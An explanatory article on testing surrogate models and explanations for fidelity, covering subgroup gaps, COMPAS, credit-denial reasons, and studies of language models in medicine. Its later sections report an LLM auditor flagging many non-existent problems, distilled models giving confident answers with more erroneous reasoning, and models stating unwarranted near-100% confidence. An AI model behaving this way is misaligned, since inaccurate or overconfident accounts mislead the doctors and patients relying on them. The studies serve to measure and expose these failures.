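Test cases may also describe people who can't exist, and a lender learns little about real applicants from a surrogate's fidelity on them. In another experiment, random changes to five facts in US census records produced impossible people 73% of the time, mostly because their capital gains or losses were negative. When both are zero, random noise makes at least one negative three times in four. Preserving the correlations between the facts did not help, but drawing real records from similar people avoided the problem.

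Fidelity can also change when the population does. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. R-squared between the two was about 0.65 in that range but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. It was again about 0.65 for the highest-income tenth, so R-squared alone would not have shown that the network was less reliable there. The network's error in predicting prices was almost 80% higher for that group than in the middle range, and the surrogate predicted the group's prices better than the network did.

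No test can cover every combination of many inputs. A test on a million patients would cover at most 3% of the possible combinations of 25 yes-or-no facts. Builders therefore assume that the models behave similarly for similar patients, which is often reasonable. Local explanations are especially hard to check because each one describes only a small region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proved that an outside auditor may need an extremely large number of queries to check whether such explanations are consistent with a model's decisions, particularly when there are many inputs.

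### Fidelity within subgroups

Suppose a hospital tests a surrogate on 10,000 patients and finds 300 disagreements with the original. Overall fidelity is 97%, but half of the disagreements fall in a group of 500 patients:

| Patients | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 150 | 98.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |

A doctor who relied on the overall figure would expect 3 disagreements in every 100 patients from the small group, and would get 30.

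Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, who found such gaps in real data, define two ways to measure them. The maximum gap is the overall fidelity minus that of the worst group:

$$\Delta = \max_j \big[\text{Fid}(\text{all}) - \text{Fid}(\text{group } j)\big]$$

In the example it is 27 points. The mean gap averages the differences between all pairs of groups and is 28.4 points here. But with ten groups, one at 70% and nine at 98.4%, it would be only 5.7 points. The maximum gap is therefore safer when there are many groups.

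The direction of the disagreements matters too. Suppose the original flags 40% of patients in the small group and 40% of everyone else. If all 150 disagreements in the small group are over patients whom only the original flags, the surrogate flags 10% of that group. An auditor relying on the surrogate could wrongly conclude that the original treats the groups very differently. If the disagreements were split evenly between the two directions, the surrogate would flag the same share of the group as the original, but often different patients.

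A small random sample may contain too few people from a group to measure its fidelity. A sample of 1,000 from this hospital would include about 50 patients from the small group. If the models agreed on 35 of them, the group's true fidelity could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. The builder can narrow this range by adding patients from the group, using their records without needing their outcomes.

### The rule of three

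Finding no disagreements doesn't prove that there are none. If two models disagree at a true rate $p$, the chance that they agree on all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a surrogate agrees with the original in all of n test cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. After 300 cases without a disagreement, the limit is about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that used the surrogate for 100,000 patients a year would see about 1,000 disagreements a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cases without a disagreement. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a more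 general formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies within subgroups. A random sample of 300 patients would include about 15 from a group that makes up 5% of the hospital's patients. If the surrogate agrees with the original on all 300, the upper limit on disagreement is 1% overall but 18% for the smaller group. The 18% comes from the exact formula, because *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation only for samples above 30.

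The cases must be independent and come from the population in which the hospital will use the surrogate. Ten scans from each of 30 patients aren't 300 independent cases, because scans of the same patient resemble each other. Cases the builder used to adjust the surrogate aren't independent either.

### Two tests of the measures

In Eshbaugh's insurance example, a linear surrogate matched a network's outputs with an R-squared of 0.92 but predicted costs less well than a linear model trained directly on the costs. This can happen because fitting a line to the network's outputs by least squares is the same as fitting one line to the true costs and another to the network's errors, then adding them. The surrogate therefore picks up any straight-line pattern in those errors, and on the data used for fitting, it can never predict costs better than the direct model.

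The size of the effect is harder to explain. If all the figures came from the same records, a linear correction would raise the share of variation that the network explains from 87% to 98%. A well-trained network should not leave room for such an easy improvement, so differences in how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models may account for part of the result. This is also the only real dataset in the paper on which a high-fidelity surrogate did worse than a directly trained linear model.

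Selbæk and Hammer tested whether explanations contain enough information to rebuild a model's predictions. They turned each explanation into one curve per input, used the curves to find the effect of each of a patient's values, and added up the effects. They calculated R-squared between these sums and the model's outputs on unseen data. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot sets an input, such as age, to the same value for everyone and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects add up the small changes in prediction as an input moves through narrow ranges, using only records already in each range.

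Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.80, accumulated local effects 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. LIME scored low partly because its fitting method shrinks its coefficients. After the researchers rescaled the curves, LIME rose to 0.76 but still came last.

SHAP's lead depended on the inputs being related. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. In five artificial datasets with independent inputs, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. Real inputs are usually related, so the real datasets are the better guide. However, the test adds up the separate effects of each input, so it doesn't measure how well a method describes interactions.

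They also damaged explanations to test whether their measure and five established ones could detect the damage. In one version they added random noise to the curves. In another they shuffled the values along each curve, so that the effect of being 80 might be assigned to people aged 30. The table shows how often each measure rated the intact explanation above the damaged one, where guessing would score 50%.

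| Measure | What it checks | Intact rated above noisy | Intact rated above shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing groups of inputs with their averages changes the prediction as the explanation implies | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| R-squared of rebuilt predictions | Whether the added effects reproduce the model's outputs | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 95.7% | 95.6% |
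| Infidelity | Whether small random changes to the inputs alter the prediction as the explanation implies | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Whether a few inputs receive most of the credit | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the credit is spread | 34.1% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation the better score, because noise tends to exaggerate the effect of a few inputs and so makes an explanation look simpler. Both metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is, so a builder can use them to judge simplicity but not fidelity. Infidelity handled noise well but usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score, because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects and changes only which values they belong to.

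Max-sensitivity did well because noisy and shuffled curves change abruptly, which it can detect. But it doesn't compare the explanation with the model's outputs, so a smooth but wrong explanation could still score well. The damage was applied to curves, the form the R-squared measure uses, which may have helped that measure. Faithfulness correlation still did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

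### Repeat fits

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still give a different explanation each time someone fits it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, fitted linear surrogates to random forests, then refitted them 50 times on resampled records. They measured how far the coefficients moved, relative to their original size:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat\beta^{(b)} - \hat\beta \rVert}{\lVert \hat\beta \rVert}$$

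where $\hat\beta$ lists the original coefficients and $\hat\beta^{(b)}$ those from refit $b$.

| Dataset | Fidelity (R-squared) | Average movement of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.98 | 1% |
| Californian house prices | 0.78 | 65% |
| Bicycle hire | 0.40 | 13% |

The housing surrogate followed its original fairly well, but its coefficients were too unstable to interpret. The bicycle surrogate gave similar coefficients each time, although it explained less than half of the original's variation.

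Highly correlated inputs can cause this instability, as they do in LIME. Kim and colleagues' analysis implies that if the original model adds two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, a small change in the data can be magnified 100-fold in the surrogate's coefficients, even if fidelity is perfect.

A fidelity score can also miss LIME's variation from run to run. In a test on census data, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found that drawing a new sample from the same records changed which input ranked as most important in 8% of explanations, while the average error stayed the same. A student network has no coefficients to read, but its builder can train several students and measure how often they give different answers for the same patient.

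### A minimum test report

The report should state where the test cases came from, how many there were and which version of the original produced the outputs. It should then cover five things:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Overall | Agreement for each class and the typical difference in scores, on independent cases that match the intended use. For an explanation, add the overlap of important inputs. |
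| Subgroups | Fidelity, number of cases and direction of disagreements for each group, with the rule-of-three limit for any group that has no disagreements. |
| Tail | Fidelity on rare and extreme cases, the difference that only 1% of cases exceed, and the largest difference found. |
| Shifted data | The same measures on later cases, another site, or values just outside the range used for fitting. Where outcomes exist, add the accuracy of both models. |
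| Repeat fits | How much fidelity, individual answers and any coefficients vary when the builder repeats the whole procedure with new samples and random starting points. |

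## Where surrogate explanations mislead in medicine, credit and criminal justice

### What ProPublica inferred about COMPAS

In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, the secret recidivism score, in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to court records. They couldn't query COMPAS about invented people, so they could study only the defendants the county had scored.

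ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the records of 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate a person medium or high risk (5 or more out of 10). The regression is a surrogate because it predicts COMPAS's rating rather than whether the person would reoffend. Its inputs were race, sex, the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

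ProPublica reported that, after allowing for the other inputs, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher COMPAS score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score on COMPAS's separate scale for violent crime. In its main news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race". The 45% figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. The regression gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If he has five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, which makes him 26% more likely to get a higher score if he is Black.

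### The wrong shape for age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the regression handled age badly. COMPAS calculates a raw score before converting it to the scale of 1 to 10. The researchers plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to someone with no prior criminal record. If every other input can only add to the risk, these lowest scores show the effect of age alone.

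The violent score falls most steeply with age among the youngest defendants, by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, then by 0.070 a year until about 35, and more slowly after that. It falls by 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, nearly as much as the 1.09 between 25 and 45. ProPublica's regression treated 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds as identical because it put them in the same age band.

Grouping ages into bands can create a false effect of race in the regression. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white defendants. If they were also younger within each band, the regression could not attribute their higher scores to age and would attribute some of the difference to race.

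Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimated age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race as an input. For the general score, a linear model's typical error was 0.573 without race and 0.562 with it. More flexible models showed similarly small differences. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

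The small difference in error is weaker evidence than it looks. With two groups of equal size, a score gap of 0.22 points between them, all else being equal, would produce roughly the drop from 0.573 to 0.562. For defendants under 33, being four years younger has an equally large effect. The gap could still come from something other than race, because the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. Their analysis undermines ProPublica's inference, but it can't establish that COMPAS ignores race. They call their account of the age effect a conjecture that only COMPAS's owner could confirm.

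They make a similar criticism of Tan and colleagues' additive surrogate of COMPAS. Its curves can represent a nonlinear effect of age, but they may also reflect the effects of missing inputs, a problem that Tan's group had detected.

### The replies

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had published a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight, which implies that the score changes linearly with age. Northpointe replied that the formula was an informal description for practitioners and left out any transformations of the inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the age effect is indeed nonlinear. Northpointe also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS can see its inputs and logic, but the critics' main concern was that defendants can't.

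The company had a stronger case on the number of inputs. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questionnaire items play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent recidivism score uses at most 26. This weakens Rudin's earlier argument about typing errors, because at an error rate of 1% per entry, about 23% of forms would have a mistake in those 26 inputs, compared with the earlier figure of 73%.

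ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues answer that a score based only on age would look just as unfair by this measure. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, also concluded that the reporters had failed to show racial bias. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a higher score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups. This part of the dispute is about which comparison defines fairness, so a better surrogate wouldn't settle it.

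The critics also made a mistake in an early version of their paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), which stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The final version corrected this to three age bands. Anyone could check the point because ProPublica had published its data and code. But the COMPAS formula was secret, so when a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down, he could not show that it had changed his score.

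### Surrogates that fit some groups worse

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for subgroup fidelity gaps in four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, then fitted two kinds of global surrogate (additive models and short decision trees) and two kinds of local explanation (LIME and SHAP). The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below overall fidelity for the neural networks.

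| Records | Prediction | Groups compared | Additive model | Tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,427 law students | Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| 48,842 people in a census | Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 21,139 intensive-care patients | Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 6,150 defendants | Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

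With the logistic regressions included, the gaps for global surrogates ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. The largest were all in the law school data. No gap in the medical and criminal justice data exceeded 1.2 points, so a large gap can't be assumed without testing. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so a builder can't tell from group size which group to check.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its values always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer inputs, as people often do to make them easier to read.

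A small gap in agreement can also hide a larger difference between groups in the medical data, where agreement means little because deaths are rare. When a tree approximated the logistic regression for intensive care, agreement in the worst-served group was only 0.6 points below average. But the tree's AUC, which here measures how well it separates patients the regression flags from those it doesn't, differed by 8.1 points between men and women.

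Balancing the training data did not reliably reduce the gaps. The researchers copied records from the smaller groups until every group was the same size, then fitted the trees again. This looked promising for the neural network in intensive care, but made the gap substantially larger for the logistic regression on the same patients. Copying records adds no new kinds of patient, and a short tree still has only a few splits to cover all the groups. For LIME, giving extra weight to the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

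To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model's predictions and their explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to worse decisions for the group with the poorer explanations. They estimated that the officer would wrongly admit or reject more than 200 of 60,000 law school applicants a year because of these gaps. They based their assumptions about human behaviour on experiments with a different task, so the number is only a rough guide.

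### The disagreement problem

Two explanation methods can identify different facts as decisive in the same case, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This can happen even if both methods query the original model correctly and make no other errors.

Suppose a lender's model gives a typical applicant a 10% risk of default. Another applicant has high debts, missed payments and several recent loan applications, and the model gives them a 40% risk. The table shows the model's output when some of these three features keep the applicant's values and the rest are set to typical values.

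| Facts set to the applicant's values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Debts | 22% |
| Missed payments | 18% |
| Recent applications | 12% |
| Debts and missed payments | 24% |
| Debts and recent applications | 26% |
| Missed payments and recent applications | 32% |
| All three | 40% |

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much each fact about an applicant matters. One starts from the typical applicant and changes a single fact to the real applicant's value. Another starts from the real applicant and sets a single fact back to its typical value. A third, Shapley values, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could change.

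| Method | Debts | Missed payments | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one fact in the typical applicant | **12** | 8 | 2 |
| Reset one fact in the real applicant | 8 | 14 | **16** |
| Shapley value | 10 | **11** | 9 |

Each method ranks a different fact first. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 25%, only resetting the recent applications would bring this person below the limit, to 24%. The other two methods rank that fact last, so an applicant who relied on them and dealt with the debts or the missed payments would still be refused.

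The methods disagree because the facts interact, and each method treats the interactions differently. A surrogate adds another source of disagreement, since several surrogates may fit the original about equally well. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis of COMPAS that considered all the models that closely approximate the score, then looked for those that depend on race the most and the least. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting only the surrogate an analyst happened to fit.

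### Giving reasons for a credit refusal

This is a practical problem for lenders in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons, so it can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Regulators can revise the commentary and their guidance on algorithms more easily than Congress can amend the Act, so a lender should check the current versions.

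If a lender uses a surrogate to explain a refusal, its letter to the applicant may give a false reason, because the surrogate may rely on facts that the original model never uses. This can happen even when both models reject the application. High average fidelity wouldn't protect the lender, which owes accurate reasons to each applicant.

A readable scorecard avoids that error, but the lender must still choose a comparison to identify the main reasons for a denial. The commentary allows the applicant's points to be compared with the average for applicants who only just passed or with the average for all applicants, and the two can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for existing debts and 15 for length of credit history. If applicants who only just passed average 45 and 30, the bigger shortfall is in debts (25 points against 15). If all applicants average 40 and 42,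 the bigger shortfall is in credit history (27 points against 20).

A lender is less likely to give a misleading reason if it calculates reasons from the original model, chooses the method before seeing any cases, and uses the same method for everyone. It can also test each reason by changing that fact in the applicant's record and running the original model again. In the example, this test would have shown that reducing the debts alone leaves the risk at 32%. An auditor should want to see these checks, because people can also deliberately design explanations that make an unfair model look acceptable.

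### An audit with planted flaws

Checking whether an explanation has found a real fault is hard when the original model's faults are unknown, so Liu and Yang planted faults in their stroke models. They made three flawed copies of each of eight clean models, for 32 models in all. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that, for example, being unconscious lowered the predicted risk. The third had a sudden jump or drop in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

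GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only queries, without being told which were flawed. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 models. All three failures were on one model, whose planted reversal was the smallest of its kind. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the result amounts to 23 successes out of 24, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. A script written to look for the three kinds of planted flaw found all 24. The script had a list of established risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. But the prompt told the language model which three kinds of flaw to report, so the study didn't measure how well it would find other kinds.

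The audits also produced many reports of minor or non-existent problems. Of 1,132 reported problems, the program could check 1,089 against the models, and 60% of those failed the preset check. For a sudden step or a subgroup, passing required an effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, which would move a predicted risk of 50% to about 56%. Liu and Yang then looked at why reports had failed:

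| Result of checking the report on the model | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Failed on average, but true for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described real but small effects. Nearly all of these were small steps in models built from decision trees, which predict in steps by design. The median effect would move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for counting an effect as present, so some of the effects were trivial.

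A hospital would find it hard to tell which reported problems are serious. The language model found a planted flaw in 69 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those. The lists for clean models were also longer, averaging 17 problems against 10 for flawed models. A hospital doesn't know in advance whether its model is flawed, so it can't treat the top item as a confirmed fault. It can check each item by querying the model again, which doesn't require patient outcomes.

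The language model's surrogates were faithful (R-squared 0.976), but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in. They are more useful as descriptions that a program can test. Giving the language model access to two neural networks' weights barely improved the match, from 0.947 to 0.951, so a vendor's refusal to share weights need not prevent a good audit.

The unexpected relationships that the language model reported were still a poor guide to medicine, since only 11% held in later patients. Checking them first against the training data raised that share to 33%, but a routine statistical scan of the same data reached 30% after the same check. After removing duplicates, Liu and Yang counted 19 relationships from the language model that passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of them. A researcher looking for new risk factors would have gained little by using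 the models.

### Surrogates of language models' medical predictions

A surrogate can also approximate a language model. Besides stroke, *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) covers heart disease, kidney function and lung function. For heart disease, the researchers invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each patient's ten-year risk. These models are several generations old, so the method matters more than the results.

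Unlike ProPublica, the researchers knew every input, because they had written the whole prompt. They also drew each invented patient's race independently of age and the other inputs, so age could not explain a difference between races.

Each model estimated kidney function from a patient's age, sex, race and blood creatinine level. Doctors once used an equation that raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%, but specialists have since rejected that adjustment. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's were only 0.8% higher. A 22.7% increase would turn a result of 50 for a white patient into 61 for an otherwise identical Black patient. Doctors commonly treat a lasting result below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient's illness could go unnoticed.

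The heart disease surrogates were less complete, explaining between 68% and 88% of the variation in the language models' answers. The rest may include interactions that a linear formula can't show. On records from 357,113 people in the UK, the GPT-4 surrogate ranked patients slightly better than a standard American risk equation, with a C-index of 0.736 against 0.726. But it predicted an average risk of 13.7%, while only 6.4% of those people had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A clinic that used the surrogate's risk estimates to decide who needs treatment would treat too many people.

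The surrogates also hid a flaw in the language models, whose answers tended to cluster around particular values, because the surrogates' outputs were smoothly spread. The researchers count this smoother spread as an advantage, and it is one if the surrogate will replace the language model. But an auditor would want to know that the language model gives many patients the same number.

The choice of formula can hide bias as well. The researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate how much air a person can breathe out, then fitted separate surrogates for men and women. The estimate was 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for white men, but 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for white women. A single surrogate with one term for race would have shown a difference of about 0.09 litres for both sexes, overstating the bias against Black men and understating the bias against Black women by nearly half.

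## Where distilled language models fail in medical and other expert work

A doctor or lawyer who uses a language model reads its reasoning as well as its final answer, and often some indication of how sure it is. Distillation can improve the answers while making the reasoning less reliable, and a test that scores only the answers won't show this.

### An audit of medical reasoning

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured answers and reasoning separately. The teacher model was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the student was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice dataset drawn from US medical licensing exams.

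The teacher supplied two reasoning traces for each of 10,178 training questions, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer. When the teacher kept getting a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the student to reproduce the traces.

They tested the student on 1,273 new questions. To check its reasoning, they took one written answer per question, split it into steps, and gave each step to another language model, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question and the correct option. They told Kimi to judge only the medical facts and ignore how confident the wording sounded. Two clinicians also labelled 450 of the steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written them or seeing Kimi's judgments.

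| | Student before distillation | Student after distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common of 64 sampled answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Steps Kimi flagged as wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps the first clinician flagged | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps the second clinician flagged | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

Both clinicians found a rise of about 13 percentage points in the error rate. They flagged fewer steps than Kimi did, so the rise is better established than the exact rate. The student's answers became shorter, but that doesn't explain the rise, because the average number of flagged steps per answer increased from 2.4 to 3.2 while the number of correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

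Even before distillation, the student's reasoning contained more errors than the teacher's, so most of the extra errors probably came from the student itself. In one case, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the distilled one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. A doctor who checked only the chosen option would have missed the mistake.

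Even on the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers often train new models on reasoning that led to correct answers, but selecting reasoning this way would let many false medical claims through.

The 64-answer vote also overstates the gain in accuracy for a doctor who asks the student once, which is 3 to 5 points rather than 9. The average share of sampled answers that were correct rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Of the 159 questions that the vote newly got right, 123 already had the correct option in second place, so a small shift in the student's answers was enough to change the winner.

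Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned which option to prefer and how an expert explanation sounds, but not the medical knowledge to get each claim right. Choosing the right answer from four options tests very few of those claims. The underlying cause remains unknown, but the researchers ruled out one alternative, that the distilled student picks an answer first and then generates reasons for it. Before writing any reasoning, it gave its eventual answer a lower probability than the original student did (64% against 75%).

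### Which students got worse

The researchers repeated the test with other student models and subjects. The accuracy figures here are based on one answer per question, and the medical rows use samples of 500 questions.

| Student and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged steps before | Flagged steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
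| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |

Flagged steps also increased in larger students, but by less. Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved in both accuracy and reasoning, perhaps because the teacher's traces supplied basic knowledge it lacked. However, Kimi gave no verdict on about 15% of Mistral-7B's steps after distillation, compared with almost none before. If all of those steps were errors, there would be no improvement in reasoning.

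The reasoning did not clearly change in school science, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, which leaves less room for unsupported claims. In mathematics, the teacher made more flagged errors than the original student (8.8% of steps), so it was a poor example to imitate.

Traces written with the answer already visible explain part of the medical result. They made up only 4.3% of the training data, but when the researchers retrained the 8B student without them, the average increase in flagged steps fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. Removing them helps but does not eliminate the increase. The researchers trained each student only once, so some differences between students may be due to chance.

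Exposing this failure requires a step-by-step review by someone who knows the subject, even if the model's final answers have been tested. The reviewer should see steps from the teacher and from the student before and after distillation, without knowing which is which.

### Certainty from a teacher that sees the answer

In one version of on-policy distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. As teacher, it scores the student's answers using extra information the student doesn't have, such as the correct solution. This gives the student better guidance, but can also teach it to sound certain without good reason.

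Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 40% of the time. When it is also given the solution, it gets 95% right and states a confidence of 95%. If the model with the solution is the teacher, training pushes the student to state 95% as well, even though the student will be given only the question in use, without the evidence that justified the teacher's confidence.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express this as

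$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\big] > 0$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly and $\mu_T(x,z)$ is the teacher's chance when it also has the information $z$. The result follows almost directly from assuming that the extra information helps, so only experiments can show how much it matters.

Their April 2026 study asked models to end each answer with a number showing how confident they were. The table shows results for one of the two distillation methods tested. The tasks were answering science questions and using software tools.

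| Model and task | Stated confidence before | Stated confidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% | 97.2% | 31.0% | 49.1% | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% | 99.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% | 88.2% | 33.8% | 45.2% | 49.3 | 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1% | 98.1% | 54.4% | 67.6% | 36.7 | 30.5 |

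In Zhang and colleagues' figures, distillation narrowed the overconfidence gap in all four cases, although they write that it widened the gap. The gap also narrowed in all four with the other method, to between 13 and 32 points. Stated confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. The evidence shows that distilled models stay badly overconfident.

Besides a small gap, a doctor needs the model to be less confident when it is wrong. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B was more confident in the correct tool-use answer than in the wrong one in 40% of pairs, counting ties as failures. After distillation, it did so in only 9%, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 100%. This measure fell in two of the four cases in the table and rose in the other two, so a builder has to test it for each model and task.

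Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had the student answer each training question several times and replaced the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's answers that were right. For Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy went from 32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose slightly. On science questions, the same model became underconfident by 12 points. The main method also needs training questions whose answers a program can check, and many clinical and legal questions don't have such answers.

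Hiding the answer from the teacher would remove this source of false certainty, but the teacher might then guide the student badly. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen3 student's correct and incorrect reasoning for the same question. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, larger Qwen3 teachers favoured the incorrect reasoning for 60% to 66% of questions, and the largest teacher did so most often. A builder can run this comparison before training, using questions with known answers.

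### Why calibration improved in the medical study

The medical student model appeared to become better calibrated after distillation, which seems to conflict with these results. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.034. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. The average gap therefore fell from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

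The two studies probably measured different kinds of confidence. Zhang's group used the number the model wrote at the end of its answer. Jiang and colleagues do not define confidence, but they report calibration beside the 64-answer vote, so they probably used the share of the 64 answers that agreed. Agreement between answers depends on the model's behaviour over many attempts, while a written number is more text that the model has learned to produce.

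A model's vote share could be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times, chooses option B in 45 of those answers (70%), and ends each with "Confidence: 97%". If the model is correct on about 70% of such questions, the vote share is well calibrated and the stated confidence is 27 points too high.

The training also differed. The medical student model learned from finished traces, nearly all written without access to the answer, and the traces were not meant to teach it to state its confidence as a number. Zhang's teacher models always had extra information. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither result can substitute for the other. A hospital should test the kind of confidence its doctors will see. If they will see a number in a single answer, good calibration over 64 answers is not evidence that the number is right.

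Neither kind of confidence measures the quality of the reasoning. The medical student model's calibration improved even though half of its judged reasoning steps contained errors, because the calibration score was based only on the final answer choice.

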